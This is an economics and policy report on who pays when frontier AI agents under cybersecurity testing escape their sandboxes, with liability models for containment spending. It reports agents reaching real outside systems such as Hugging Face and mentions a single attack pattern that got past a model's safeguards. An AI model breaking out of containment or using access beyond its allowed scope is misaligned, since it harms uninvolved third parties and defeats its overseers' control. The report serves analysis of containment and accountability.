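# Security externalities from frontier AI agent testing, and who pays for them

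## How agents are tested and who is exposed to the tests

Security externalities from AI agent testing are the costs outsiders bear when a company tests what its AI model can do to computers and networks, and the test reaches someone else's systems. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their day, test them before release, sometimes by asking a model to break into a practice network. If the barrier around that network fails, the model may break into a real one, whose owner must then investigate the intrusion and repair the damage. From July 2026, several developers disclosed that this had happened in their own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first. Meta followed in August, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), and Google had done so by mid-September, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven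 weeks apart* (2026).

### Agents and evaluations

An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running code or using websites. The model receives a goal and writes a command. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before a task ends. What an agent can affect depends on the model's skill, but also on which machine runs the commands and what that machine can reach. In a request for public comment, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) describes agent systems as able to take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems.

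An evaluation is a test run that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers, the companies that build and test the models, run many evaluations before release because the results determine which protections the released model needs. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. According to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a firm sets a level of ability at which a model could enable serious harm, tests whether the model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has. Regulators have started to expect testing too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that evaluation by outsiders now appears in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in Illinois' SB 315. The Illinois text requires large developers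 to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

### A capture-the-flag exercise

One common test of an agent's hacking ability is modeled on capture the flag, a contest for human security teams. Anthropic uses such contests, among other methods, to measure what its models can do. Evaluators set up a small network of virtual computers and hide a piece of secret text, the flag, on one of them. The agent starts on a different machine. Its instructions describe a fictional scenario, in which it might play an employee of an invented company, and ask it to break into the machine that holds the flag and bring the text back. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the challenge as open-ended, with no prescribed method.

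In a simple run, the agent might scan the network for machines that respond and find a web server. It tries some common passwords on the login page, and one works. In a settings file on the server, it finds the password to a database, which contains the flag. A short program then compares the text the agent submits with the text the evaluators hid. Much of the format's appeal is that scoring takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute.

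Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 such challenges from a benchmark called Cybench. Once the best models pass nearly all challenges of this kind, the score no longer shows the limits of their ability, and if a solution is already public, a model may have seen it in training. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking tests for developers, makes both points. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* adds that isolated tasks miss how real attacks work, since an attacker usually has to string several together. Irregular sells the harder tests and so has an interest in the argument, but the argument is consistent with Anthropic's practice of adding benchmarks as its models have improved.

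The newer tests are much closer to real crime. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee at a medium-sized company. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract data from the live database and try to avoid detection. An exercise like this differs from an actual attack mainly in who owns the target. This is a risk to outsiders, because an agent that strays onto a real network may see little to distinguish it from the practice one. Anthropic notes that practice networks commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target does not by itself clearly show a model that it has left the simulation.

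### Why safeguards come off, and what containment does

A released model comes with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that look for misuse. Developers often switch some of these off for an evaluation, partly because a model that refuses a task scores as though it could not do it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists refusals among the effects that can make a model look less capable than it is. Attackers also find ways around safeguards, and testing only the protected model would tell a developer little about what the model can do once they are bypassed. The same playbook describes how the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards across the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied.

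Tests differ in how many safeguards they remove. In some, Anthropic removes only the filters and monitoring it adds to a released model. In others, it also uses "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the safety training. Measuring raw ability is a reason to turn off filters that block commands, because blocking changes the score, but it is not a reason to turn off monitors that only alert staff, which don't affect it.

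Evaluators also have reasons to run agents for a long time and in large numbers. An agent's measured ability depends on how much computing it may use. OpenAI's playbook cites AI Security Institute tests in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, improved performance on simulated networks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. Testing before a release typically involves at least thousands of simulations across several models, with a turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours, according to Irregular, so nobody can read all the output as it is produced.

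Containment is the set of measures meant to keep a model under test from affecting anything outside the test. The main measure is usually a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions while restricting what code it can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. Evaluators can also cut the internet connection, tell the agent which systems are in scope, watch the logs and stop a run that goes wrong. It also helps to check beforehand that the task has a solution, since an agent stuck on an impossible task may look for a solution outside the test.

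It is hard to isolate a test environment completely and still run a useful test. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave its sandboxed models access to an internal package server, which had its own connection to the internet. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is at times critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate the danger. Monitoring is also difficult, because the logs of a hacking test consist largely of attacks. Standard alarms go off constantly, and a reviewer has to pick out an attack that reached an unintended target from all the intended ones.

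Good containment takes money and staff time, and sometimes makes tests less realistic. When the other safeguards are off, the safety of a test depends on containment. Anthropic writes that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

### The parties

The developer decides whether to run a test, which safeguards to leave on and how much to spend on containment. It often shares the work with an evaluation partner, an outside firm or institute that builds or runs evaluations. OpenAI uses outsiders to evaluate its models independently and review its methods, and has outside subject experts probe its models directly. Anthropic values partners because they provide more varied test environments than it could build alone. Developer and partner can agree in advance who will check the network connection and who will pay for any damage if nobody checks it.

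Other parties have no such agreement. A platform is a service that many others rely on, such as PyPI, the public registry where programmers publish Python software, or Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A bystander is a person or organisation that is harmed by a test and has no contract with the developer. Many platforms are bystanders themselves, and harm to a platform can spread. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) describes how this happens with a malicious package: automated scanners pick it up, users of the registry install it, and credentials exposed on one system give access to others. Bystanders have no chance to refuse the risk or charge for it, and they may never have heard of the developer.

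Insurers may pay through the developer's liability policy or the victim's cyber insurance. An August article in Fortune (2026) argued that insurers lack a trusted outside basis for evaluating catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Taxpayers fund the police who investigate intrusions and the public bodies that work on testing. For instance, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect Cyber, software that saves evaluators from building a new sandbox and scripts for every hacking test. Such funding may make careful testing cheaper for private developers.

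### What a test can cost outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone other than the people who decide on it. If a household keeps a guard dog that barks at night, the owners decide whether to keep it and how well to train it, but the neighbours lose sleep. The neighbours may also gain something if burglars avoid the street. Testing can likewise both harm and benefit outsiders. An evaluation that reveals a dangerous ability before release protects people who will never know about it, so outsiders would still come to some harm if nobody ran hacking tests.

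The costs on the other side are mostly those of any computer intrusion:

| Cost | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Investigation | Finding out what the agent reached, copied or changed |
| Repair | Rebuilding servers, closing the hole, restoring altered data |
| Replacing credentials | Cancelling and reissuing passwords, keys and access tokens that may have leaked |
| Notifying users | Working out whose data the agent could read, and telling them |
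| Extra prevention | Buying monitoring or stronger defences after the event |
| Server load | Supplying the bandwidth and computing power that agents use up, and coping with outages |
| Staff or volunteer time | Taking hours away from other work, paid or unpaid |

Several of these can arise without lasting damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. At the time of writing, the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data, and said it would contact anyone affected. Checking its public models for tampering also took work, although the company found no evidence of any.

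Agents can overload a server without breaking into it. Sustained agent activity knocked out OpenAI's own package server in July 2026, and the same traffic might do more harm to a small public service. Staff time is part of most of the other entries, so simply adding the entries together would count some hours twice. It has its own row because volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software and don't bill anyone for their hours. Extra prevention is the hardest entry to value. Some of it fixes weaknesses that a criminal would eventually have found, so the victim gets some benefit from that spending.

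The developer also bears losses. OpenAI describes its response to the July incident as a substantial engineering effort, with significant cost and delays to its research. A developer can weigh its own losses when deciding how carefully to test. Only the losses that fall on others are externalities.

### Testing, data gathering and customer use

AI companies can also burden outsiders in ways unrelated to testing. They or their suppliers gather training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk and add load to other people's servers. After a model is released, customers may use it to commit crimes. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google had disrupted a planned attack by hackers who had used a large language model to find a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic banned a user with limited coding skills who had used its Claude model to develop malicious software.

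Victims may face similar costs in each case, but different people make the decisions that lead to them. In a test, the developer and its partner choose the task, the safeguards and the network connection, and any harm to outsiders is accidental. In crawling, the operator deliberately sends requests to other people's servers, and the load on those servers is a routine by-product of collecting data. In criminal use, a customer picks the target, and the developer influences what happens through the safeguards on the released model. A better sandbox would therefore not prevent harm from crawling or criminal use, and a count of AI-assisted crimes does not measure how often tests go wrong.

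Developers also train agents by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and OpenAI runs some of this training in the same kind of sandbox as its evaluations. A leak from such a training run exposes the same outsiders for the same reasons, so it makes sense to count it with testing.

### Who pays, and who would need to

Who pays for security externalities is both a factual question and a question about incentives. The factual question is whose money and working hours go into putting things right after an incident. The incentive question is who would have to bear the cost for developers to take the right amount of care, which means adding precautions as long as another dollar spent prevents more than a dollar of expected harm to everyone.

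A victim can be compensated without the developer gaining any added reason to be careful. This happens when the victim's insurer covers the loss and cannot recover the money from the developer. A regulator's fine does give the developer a reason to be careful, but if the treasury keeps the fine, the victim remains uncompensated.

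## Economic theory: why a developer may spend too little on containment

A developer that counts only its own losses from an incident will tend to spend less on containment than would be best for everyone. Economists made this argument about pollution long before they applied it to computer security, and a small model is enough to state it.

### The basic model

Suppose a developer spends x on containment before running a hacking evaluation. The probability of an incident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. If an incident happens, the developer loses L (its own loss) and everyone else together loses E (the outside loss).

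The developer's expected cost is x + p(x)L. A developer that minimises this sum stops spending once another dollar would reduce its expected losses by less than a dollar. The expected cost to everyone, including outsiders, is x + p(x)(L + E). Another dollar would still reduce outsiders' expected losses when the developer stops, so the level of spending that minimises the total expected cost is higher.

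As an invented example, take p(x) = 0.2e^(−x), L = 10 and E = 40, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The chance of an incident is 20% without containment, and each million spent cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. Another dollar of containment reduces the developer's expected loss by 2e^(−x) dollars, which falls to one dollar when x = ln 2, or about $0.69 million. If losses to others are included, the reduction is 10e^(−x) dollars, which falls to one dollar when x = ln 10, or about $2.30 million.

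| $ millions | No containment | Developer's choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on containment | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Probability of an incident | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Developer's expected cost, including spending | 2.00 | 1.69 | 2.50 |
| Outsiders' expected loss | 8.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Total expected cost | 10.00 | 5.69 | 3.30 |

The developer in this example halves the chance of an incident and stops there, because further spending would cost it more than it would save it. Moving to the level of spending that is best overall would cost the developer another $0.81 million, net of its own savings, and save outsiders $3.2 million. Even that level leaves a 2% chance of an incident, because removing the remaining risk would cost more than it would save in total.

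The gap comes entirely from the outside loss, E. If an agent only knocks out the developer's own package server, E is zero and the developer's choice is also the best one for society. A commentary from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, compares the escapes of 2026 to industrial accidents, most of which stay inside the plant while a few spread into the surrounding community.

The model describes a developer that knows p(x) and cares only about money. People at AI companies may well care about strangers for other reasons, which the model leaves out.

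### Who can protect and who suffers

The computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that poor incentives cause at least as much insecurity as poor technology does. Some of his evidence comes from disputes over cash machine withdrawals. US banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while US banks suffered much less.

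US banks also spent less on security than the European ones, but used the money more effectively. The wrong incentive seems to have reduced the quality of the effort more than the size of the budget. In the containment model, x therefore has to stand for precautions that work, and a large security budget is weak evidence that a developer's tests are safe. The countries surely differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

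Anderson's other example, which he credits to the economist Hal Varian, is closer to the case of an AI agent escaping a test. Around 2000, attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Someone might spend $100 on software to protect their own computer, but probably wouldn't spend even $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon or Microsoft.

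*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares computer insecurity to air pollution, because people who connect insecure machines to the internet don't bear the full consequences. It adds that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. In an evaluation, that will usually be the developer or its partner, because bystanders don't know a test is taking place.

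### How much protection is worth buying

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the standard model of security spending. An attack on a firm's data occurs with probability t, succeeds with probability v if the firm adds no protection, and costs the firm λ if it succeeds. Spending z on protection lowers the chance of success to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise [v − S(z, v)]tλ − z, the reduction in its expected loss minus the spending. The developer's calculation in the containment model is the same, but in different notation.

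Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm is risk-neutral (it cares only about the average outcome) and decides once how much to spend. They also assume that each extra dollar helps, but less than the one before, and they exclude catastrophic losses. For two broad families of the function S, they prove that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect without that spending.

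The invented example belongs to one of these families. Without containment, the developer's own expected loss is 2.00 and everyone's combined expected loss is 10.00. The developer spends 0.69, or 35% of its own expected loss, but the best amount is about 2.3, or 23% of the combined loss. The 37% rule limits worthwhile spending only for the losses it is applied to, so a developer that applied it to its own losses alone would never spend more than 0.74, about a third of the best amount.

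Gordon and Loeb's original model includes only the firm's own losses. Gordon and co-authors added externalities in 2015. According to the summary in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), they showed that when a breach can spread to others, the best level of security spending for society is higher than the level the firm would choose.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% figure holds for every reasonable S. The figure also assumes no new fixed costs, so it would not apply to a developer that has to build a secure testing facility first. Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) drops the single decision and models attacks that arrive in clusters. Testing incidents might also cluster, since a developer may reuse one badly configured environment for hundreds of runs.

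Gordon and Loeb also found that protecting the most vulnerable data is not always worthwhile. In one of their two families of breach-probability functions, spending reduces the risk to a very vulnerable data set so little that the firm should spend nothing on protecting it. By the same logic, a developer whose test is extremely hard to contain may do better to choose a different test than to spend more on containment.

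A firm may also spend nothing on defence because it has too little at stake. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives a threshold for this in a model of firms that deploy AI. If the AI's capability multiplied by the firm's loss from a breach is 1 or less, in the model's units, the firm does best to spend nothing. Above 1, its best spending per unit of AI deployed is the square root of that product, minus 1. For example, a firm exactly at the threshold spends nothing, even if its breaches cost outsiders four times what they cost the firm. If it counted everyone's losses, the product would be 5 and it would spend 1.24 per unit.

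### When other firms are careless

The discussion so far has considered one firm deciding alone. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, study situations where a firm can take every precaution and still suffer from someone else's carelessness. Their main example is two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Each can screen the bags it checks in, but has no time to screen bags transferred from the other airline.

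In their numerical example, an airline that doesn't screen bags has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, and a 10% chance of passing on a bomb that destroys one of the other airline's planes. An explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If both airlines screen, each pays 185. If only one screens, its expected cost is 285, made up of 185 for screening and 100 for the risk from transferred bags, while the other airline expects to lose 200. If neither screens, each expects to lose 280.

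An airline should therefore screen if the other one does, because 185 is less than 200, but not if the other one doesn't, because 285 is more than 280. Both screening and neither screening are stable outcomes, so the airlines could remain without screening even though each would be better off by 95 if both screened. In general, both outcomes are stable when screening costs between pL(1 − q) and pL, where p is the chance of a bomb from the airline's own bags, q is the chance of one from the other airline, and L is the loss.

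The result depends on Kunreuther and Heal's assumption that two explosions are no worse than one, so an airline that may lose a plane anyway gains less from screening. If losses added up, an airline facing a careless neighbour would expect to lose 300 without screening and 285 with it, and would always screen. They also assume that airlines are identical, that each screens fully or not at all, and that an airline's screening of its own bags is perfect.

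Something similar could happen among AI developers if they share a reputation. Suppose one serious incident would lead governments to restrict hacking tests at every company, and a second would change little. A careful developer would still face the restrictions if a careless one caused an incident, so it would get less benefit from its spending on containment. If enough developers committed to strict containment at once, the others might find it worthwhile to follow. This reasoning assumes that the firms can hurt one another. A volunteer who maintains a package registry can't endanger a developer's tests in return, so the simpler model of own and outside loss describes that relationship better.

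### Shared evaluation partners

Developers and their evaluation partners have to divide the work of containment between them. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2002), studied how much effort several parties will put into keeping a shared system working. Each party gains some value if the system holds and pays for its own effort. What they do depends on how their efforts combine:

- With total effort, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when citizens pile stones onto one city wall. The party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, the others free-ride, and the total is too low.
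- With a weakest link, reliability depends on the least effort that anyone makes, as when each family guards one stretch of the wall. The party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all, since effort beyond that level is wasted.
- With best shot, only the greatest single effort counts, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one matters. One party does the work and the rest do nothing.

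The weakest-link case best fits the barrier around a shared test. The partner may configure the network while the developer chooses which safeguards to remove and how to monitor the run. A hole in the network can let an agent out however careful the developer is. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has 10 at stake and its partner has 6, each pays for its own part, and the incident probability depends on whichever spends less. The partner spends 0.18. The developer then has no reason to spend more, so the chance of an incident is about 17%, compared with the 10% the developer would have chosen on its own.

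Varian also shows that two identical parties in a weakest-link system can reach the effort level that is best for them both. But his calculation includes only the parties that supply effort. In an evaluation, most of the loss may fall on people who supply none, so a developer and partner could cooperate perfectly and still spend too little on containment.

Some parts of the work follow the other patterns. Checking whether a supposedly isolated network can reach the internet is close to best shot, because one competent check by either party is enough. In Varian's model one party always runs the check, but in practice each may assume that the other has done so.

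A partner's general security benefits all its clients, so it is closer to the total-effort case. According to *The AI safety test is becoming a safety risk*, Anthropic and Meta models both reached outside systems in separate evaluations that Irregular ran, after misconfigurations had opened paths to the internet. In an example where four developers use the same partner, each has 10 at stake if the partner's setup fails. If each decides alone how much to contribute to a better setup, they will contribute 0.69 in total, no more than a single client would. The best total for the four developers is 2.08, even without counting the outside loss.

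A developer can try to solve this by contract, but it may not be able to see how carefully the partner works. Anderson and Moore call this a hidden-action problem. The usual example is an insured person who behaves recklessly because the insurer can't watch. The developer could inspect the partner's network, but the cost would offset some of the savings from outsourcing.

### Reputation

One objection is that a developer whose test harms a third party may lose customers and regulators' trust, and so bear some of the outside loss itself. Suppose an incident in the basic example also costs the developer $10 million in business lost to rivals. The rivals gain what the developer loses, so the total cost of an incident stays the same, but the developer now has $20 million at stake. It spends $1.39 million on containment, the chance of an incident falls to 5%, and the total expected cost falls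 from $5.69 million to $3.89 million. This closes about three quarters of the gap, although the developer still bears much less than the full harm.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formally models how reputation can work in the AI industry. It considers a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot does something unsafe, like giving unqualified legal advice, the travel agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The supplier loses nothing directly, but it has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge higher fees for a safer model. It may still invest too little, because bargaining over the fees leaves it with only part of the benefit. The customer firms, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because they compete with each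 other.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers. The accidents also happen in products that someone has paid for, which makes it easier for reputation to discipline the developer. When a test escapes containment, the victims may not be the developer's customers, whose own product is unchanged. For reputation to work, those customers would have to punish the developer for harming somebody else.

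A developer's reputation also suffers only if people learn that it caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "externality of action" for the harm an agent does to people who never agreed to its use, and says nobody can make the responsible party pay without a record that links the harm to its source. In July, Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems days before OpenAI revealed that its models had carried it out, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. If the public would learn who was responsible only half the time, the expected loss of reputation would halve. A developer can also protect its reputation by staying quiet, which costs less than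 better containment but does nothing for the victim.

Competition may further weaken the effect of reputation. The International AI Safety Report warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, and careful containment also takes time. However, the loss of reputation may not be proportional to the harm. A minor but embarrassing incident could cost a developer more than it cost the victims, and a developer that feared such publicity might spend too much on containment.

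### Bargaining with the victims

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining is free and everyone knows the facts, the party causing a harm and the party suffering it will agree on the efficient level of care. They will do so whichever side the law favors, so the law affects only who pays whom.

Bargaining works in the basic example if a single known victim bears the whole outside loss. Raising containment spending from 0.69 to 2.30 costs the developer a net 0.81 and saves the victim 3.20, so both gain if the victim pays the developer any amount in between. If the victim has the right to refuse the risk, the developer must buy permission, and it will spend the same 2.30 on containment to keep the price down. A developer and a large platform might reach a similar deal, agreeing on limits to test traffic and an emergency contact, if the platform could check that the developer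 kept its word.

If the same outside loss were divided equally among 4,000 organisations, better containment would save each of them $800 on average, probably less than a lawyer would charge to review the agreement. Each would also prefer to let the others pay. Nobody could list the 4,000 in advance, because an agent that strays finds its targets during the test.

Deals can fail even among a few firms that know one another. In Tsoy's model, the customer firms would sometimes gain as a group by paying the supplier to invest more in safety, but each firm negotiates its own fee, and they never make the extra payment. Developers and evaluation partners have contracts, so they can bargain over who does what, but they have no reason to bargain on behalf of outsiders.

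### The benefits of testing

Better containment may not remove all the risk. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Suppose the example includes an additional 5 percentage points of risk that remain however much the developer spends. The best amount of containment doesn't change, because an extra dollar still reduces risk by as much as before. But every test now carries another $2.5 million in expected losses, of which outsiders bear $2 million, and the developer can avoid them only by running a different test or none.

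Outsiders may also lose if the developer cancels the test. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after internal tests found "critical" cyber capabilities. A less thorough developer might have released such a model without knowing it had them. If testing falls behind, a model that can hack companies or help develop biological weapons could reach the public before anyone knows what it can do, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

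A charge on testing could therefore make outsiders less safe. In the basic example, without the fixed 5 points, a test might be worth 3 to the developer and 5 to everyone else. The developer runs it because its own expected cost is 1.69. A flat fee of 2 per test raises that cost to 3.69, so the developer cancels the test. A developer that valued the test more highly would pay the fee but still spend only 0.69 on containment, because the fee doesn't depend on how careful it is.

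A charge equal to the expected harm to outsiders is better, because more containment reduces the charge. The developer would now spend 2.30 on containment. But its total cost would be 3.30, so it would still cancel the test, which is worth only 3 to it. Society would lose 4.70, the full value of the test (8) minus its full cost (3.30). The developer would cancel because it pays for the harm to outsiders but receives nothing for the benefits to them. A law requiring the test before release, or public funding towards its cost, could correct this.

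The argument doesn't justify careless testing, because a well-contained test can often provide the same information as a poorly contained one. Outsiders can then get most of the benefit with much less of the harm. The argument is strongest where containment makes a test less realistic. It applies only to tests that might change a decision, and a developer may run some tests mainly to advertise its model's capabilities.

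### Direction and size

In most of these models, a developer that doesn't pay for the harm an incident causes outsiders has too little reason to contain its tests. *The Adversarial Discount* cites an exception from Acemoglu and colleagues (2016), in which attackers who choose their targets can reverse this result. A burglar alarm, for instance, may send the burglar next door, so households may buy too many alarms. This could apply to platforms that defend themselves against stray agents. It seems less relevant to the developer's containment, because a working sandbox protects every outside target.

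Theory is a much weaker guide to the size of the shortfall. In the example, if a dollar of containment were half as effective, so that p(x) = 0.2e^(−0.5x), the developer would spend nothing and the best amount would be 3.22. If a dollar were twice as effective, the developer would spend 0.69 and the best amount would be only 1.50. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities of an attack and of its success, and that potential losses, especially very large ones, are also hard to estimate.

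The outside loss, E, matters even more. With E at 40, the developer's choice wastes $2.39 million per test compared with the best level of containment. With E at 4, the developer still spends too little, but the waste is about $64,000 per test, and a regulator could easily spend more than that trying to prevent it.

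## Economic theory: when making the tester pay works

A developer that had to pay for all the harm its tests did to outsiders would treat that harm as its own loss, and would choose the level of containment that is best for society as a whole. Courts can create this incentive by ordering developers to compensate their victims. How well this works depends on the rule the courts apply and on how much of the harm developers end up paying for.

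### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence rule makes people pay for an accident they cause only if they took too little care, while strict liability makes them pay however careful they were. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

To apply negligence, a court has to decide how much care is enough. Economists usually use a test that the American judge Learned Hand applied in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under the Hand formula, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

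In the invented example from the previous section, an incident costs the developer $10 million and outsiders $40 million, and a developer that considers only its own losses spends $0.69 million on containment. Spending another $1.61 million, for a total of $2.30 million, would reduce the total expected loss from $5 million to $1 million, so a developer that doesn't do it is negligent. Spending a further $1 million would prevent only $0.63 million of expected harm, so a developer that doesn't do that isn't negligent.

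If courts are accurate and victims always collect, both rules lead the developer to spend $2.30 million. Under strict liability, it bears the total expected cost, which reaches its minimum of $3.30 million at that level of spending. Under negligence, spending $2.30 million frees it from liability, so it expects to pay $2.50 million, including its own losses. If it spent any less, it would be liable for all of the victims' losses and expect to pay more than $3.30 million.

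The remaining $0.80 million of expected harm falls on outsiders under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. A test therefore costs the developer less than it costs society under negligence. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that this leads to too much risky activity. A careful driver who is never liable may go for a drive on a whim, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Suppose the developer could run the test up to four times a year, with successive runs worth $6 million, $4 million, $3 million and $2 million to it. It would run the test three times under negligence but only twice under strict liability, because the third run is worth less than its full cost of $3.30 million.

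Strict liability, though, can stop tests that are worthwhile only because outsiders benefit from them, as can a charge equal to the expected harm. Negligence in effect subsidises testing by leaving outsiders to bear some of the harm. But the subsidy is poorly targeted because it is largest for the tests with the most remaining risk, whatever their benefits.

Strict liability also requires less of the courts, which only have to measure the harm. Under negligence, they must also work out what the developer did and what it should have done, and they can't enforce precautions they can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. How attentively staff read the logs of a test may be just as hard to establish.

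Courts' mistakes about the right standard also affect how much developers spend. If developers knew that courts would accept $1 million of containment, they would spend exactly that, and the chance of an incident would be 7.4%. If courts demanded more than about $3.2 million, developers would find it cheaper to spend $2.30 million and pay for any harm. Developers that can't predict the standard tend to overspend as a precaution.

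Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticises courts for generally applying strict liability only to activities that are uncommon as well as dangerous. Few organisations run advanced hacking tests on AI agents today. If thousands did, the tests might no longer qualify for strict liability, even though the total risk had grown.

### The cheapest cost avoider

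The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that liability should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. If an evaluator could close an unintended network connection in an hour, while thousands of organisations would each need better defences to keep the agent out, the evaluator is the cheapest cost avoider. If the agent gets in with a password that a company published by mistake, the company may be the cheapest cost avoider, because it could have changed the password in minutes.

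Shavell points out that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Often it is best for both to take some care, and then both need a reason to.

A developer and its evaluation partner may both contribute to an accident. Under strict liability they share the damages, so if they decide separately, each considers only its own share and takes too little care. Under negligence, a firm that is careless while the other is careful pays for the whole loss, which gives each a stronger incentive to be careful. Strict liability works as well as negligence if the two firms coordinate their precautions.

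### Harm that nobody traces

Some victims never notice an intrusion, and others can't find out who was behind it. If outsiders recover only a quarter of their losses on average, the developer in the example expects an incident to cost it $10 million in its own losses and $10 million in damages, or $20 million in total. Under strict liability it therefore spends $1.39 million on containment, as it did when an incident would have cost it $10 million in lost business, and the chance of an incident is again 5%.

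Shavell's solution is to divide damages by the probability that the injurer has to pay. Here that multiplies damages by four, which returns the expected payment to $40 million and spending to $2.30 million.

In practice a court would have to guess the multiplier. If outsiders could actually recover half of their losses, quadruple damages would lead the developer to spend $2.89 million. The total expected cost would be $3.45 million, about the same as with no multiplier ($3.46 million). A multiplier on every incident would also give developers another reason to hide incidents. Shavell would reserve extra damages for harm that is likely to go unnoticed, as when a firm dumps toxic waste at night. Under that rule, a developer would pay ordinary damages if it promptly told its victims, but would risk paying several times as much if it hid the incident.

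Negligence works better than strict liability when outsiders don't recover all their losses, because a developer that takes enough care escapes liability completely. If outsiders recovered slightly more than 31%, the developer in the example would spend the full $2.30 million under negligence, but only about $1.5 million under strict liability. But at 25%, it would save a little by being negligent, and would spend $1.39 million under either rule.

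Sometimes a victim has a suspect but no proof. For example, either a test agent or a criminal might have used a stolen password. Courts traditionally make a defendant pay for the full loss if it more likely than not caused the harm, and pay nothing otherwise. A developer that was always 40% likely to be responsible would therefore never pay. Under proportional liability, which courts have sometimes used, it would pay 40% of the loss each time. Shavell shows that this can restore the right incentives if courts can estimate the probabilities.

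### Defendants that cannot pay

Someone who can't pay the full damages they might owe is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a person with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. They may therefore take too little care, or do something they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. For instance, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

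The problem is again less severe under negligence. Suppose a firm with $30 million in assets runs the test in the example, where an incident costs $50 million in total. Under strict liability it has only $30 million at stake, so it spends $1.79 million. Under negligence it spends the full $2.30 million, because this is cheaper than risking all its assets. Below about $22.5 million in assets, negligence fails as well. (These figures follow Shavell in ignoring the effect of spending on care on what the firm has left to pay.)

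A large developer could probably pay for an incident of this size, but a small evaluation partner might not be able to. One remedy is vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for harm caused by another, as employers do for their employees. A developer liable for its partner's mistakes would have a reason to inspect the partner's network or choose a more careful partner.

Another remedy is to charge for the risk in advance. Shavell describes a firm with $100,000 whose pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm could not pay for the harm in full, but it could pay a charge of $10,000, the expected loss. A government could also require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this would exclude some firms whose activities are worth the risk. Compulsory insurance and criminal penalties are further options.

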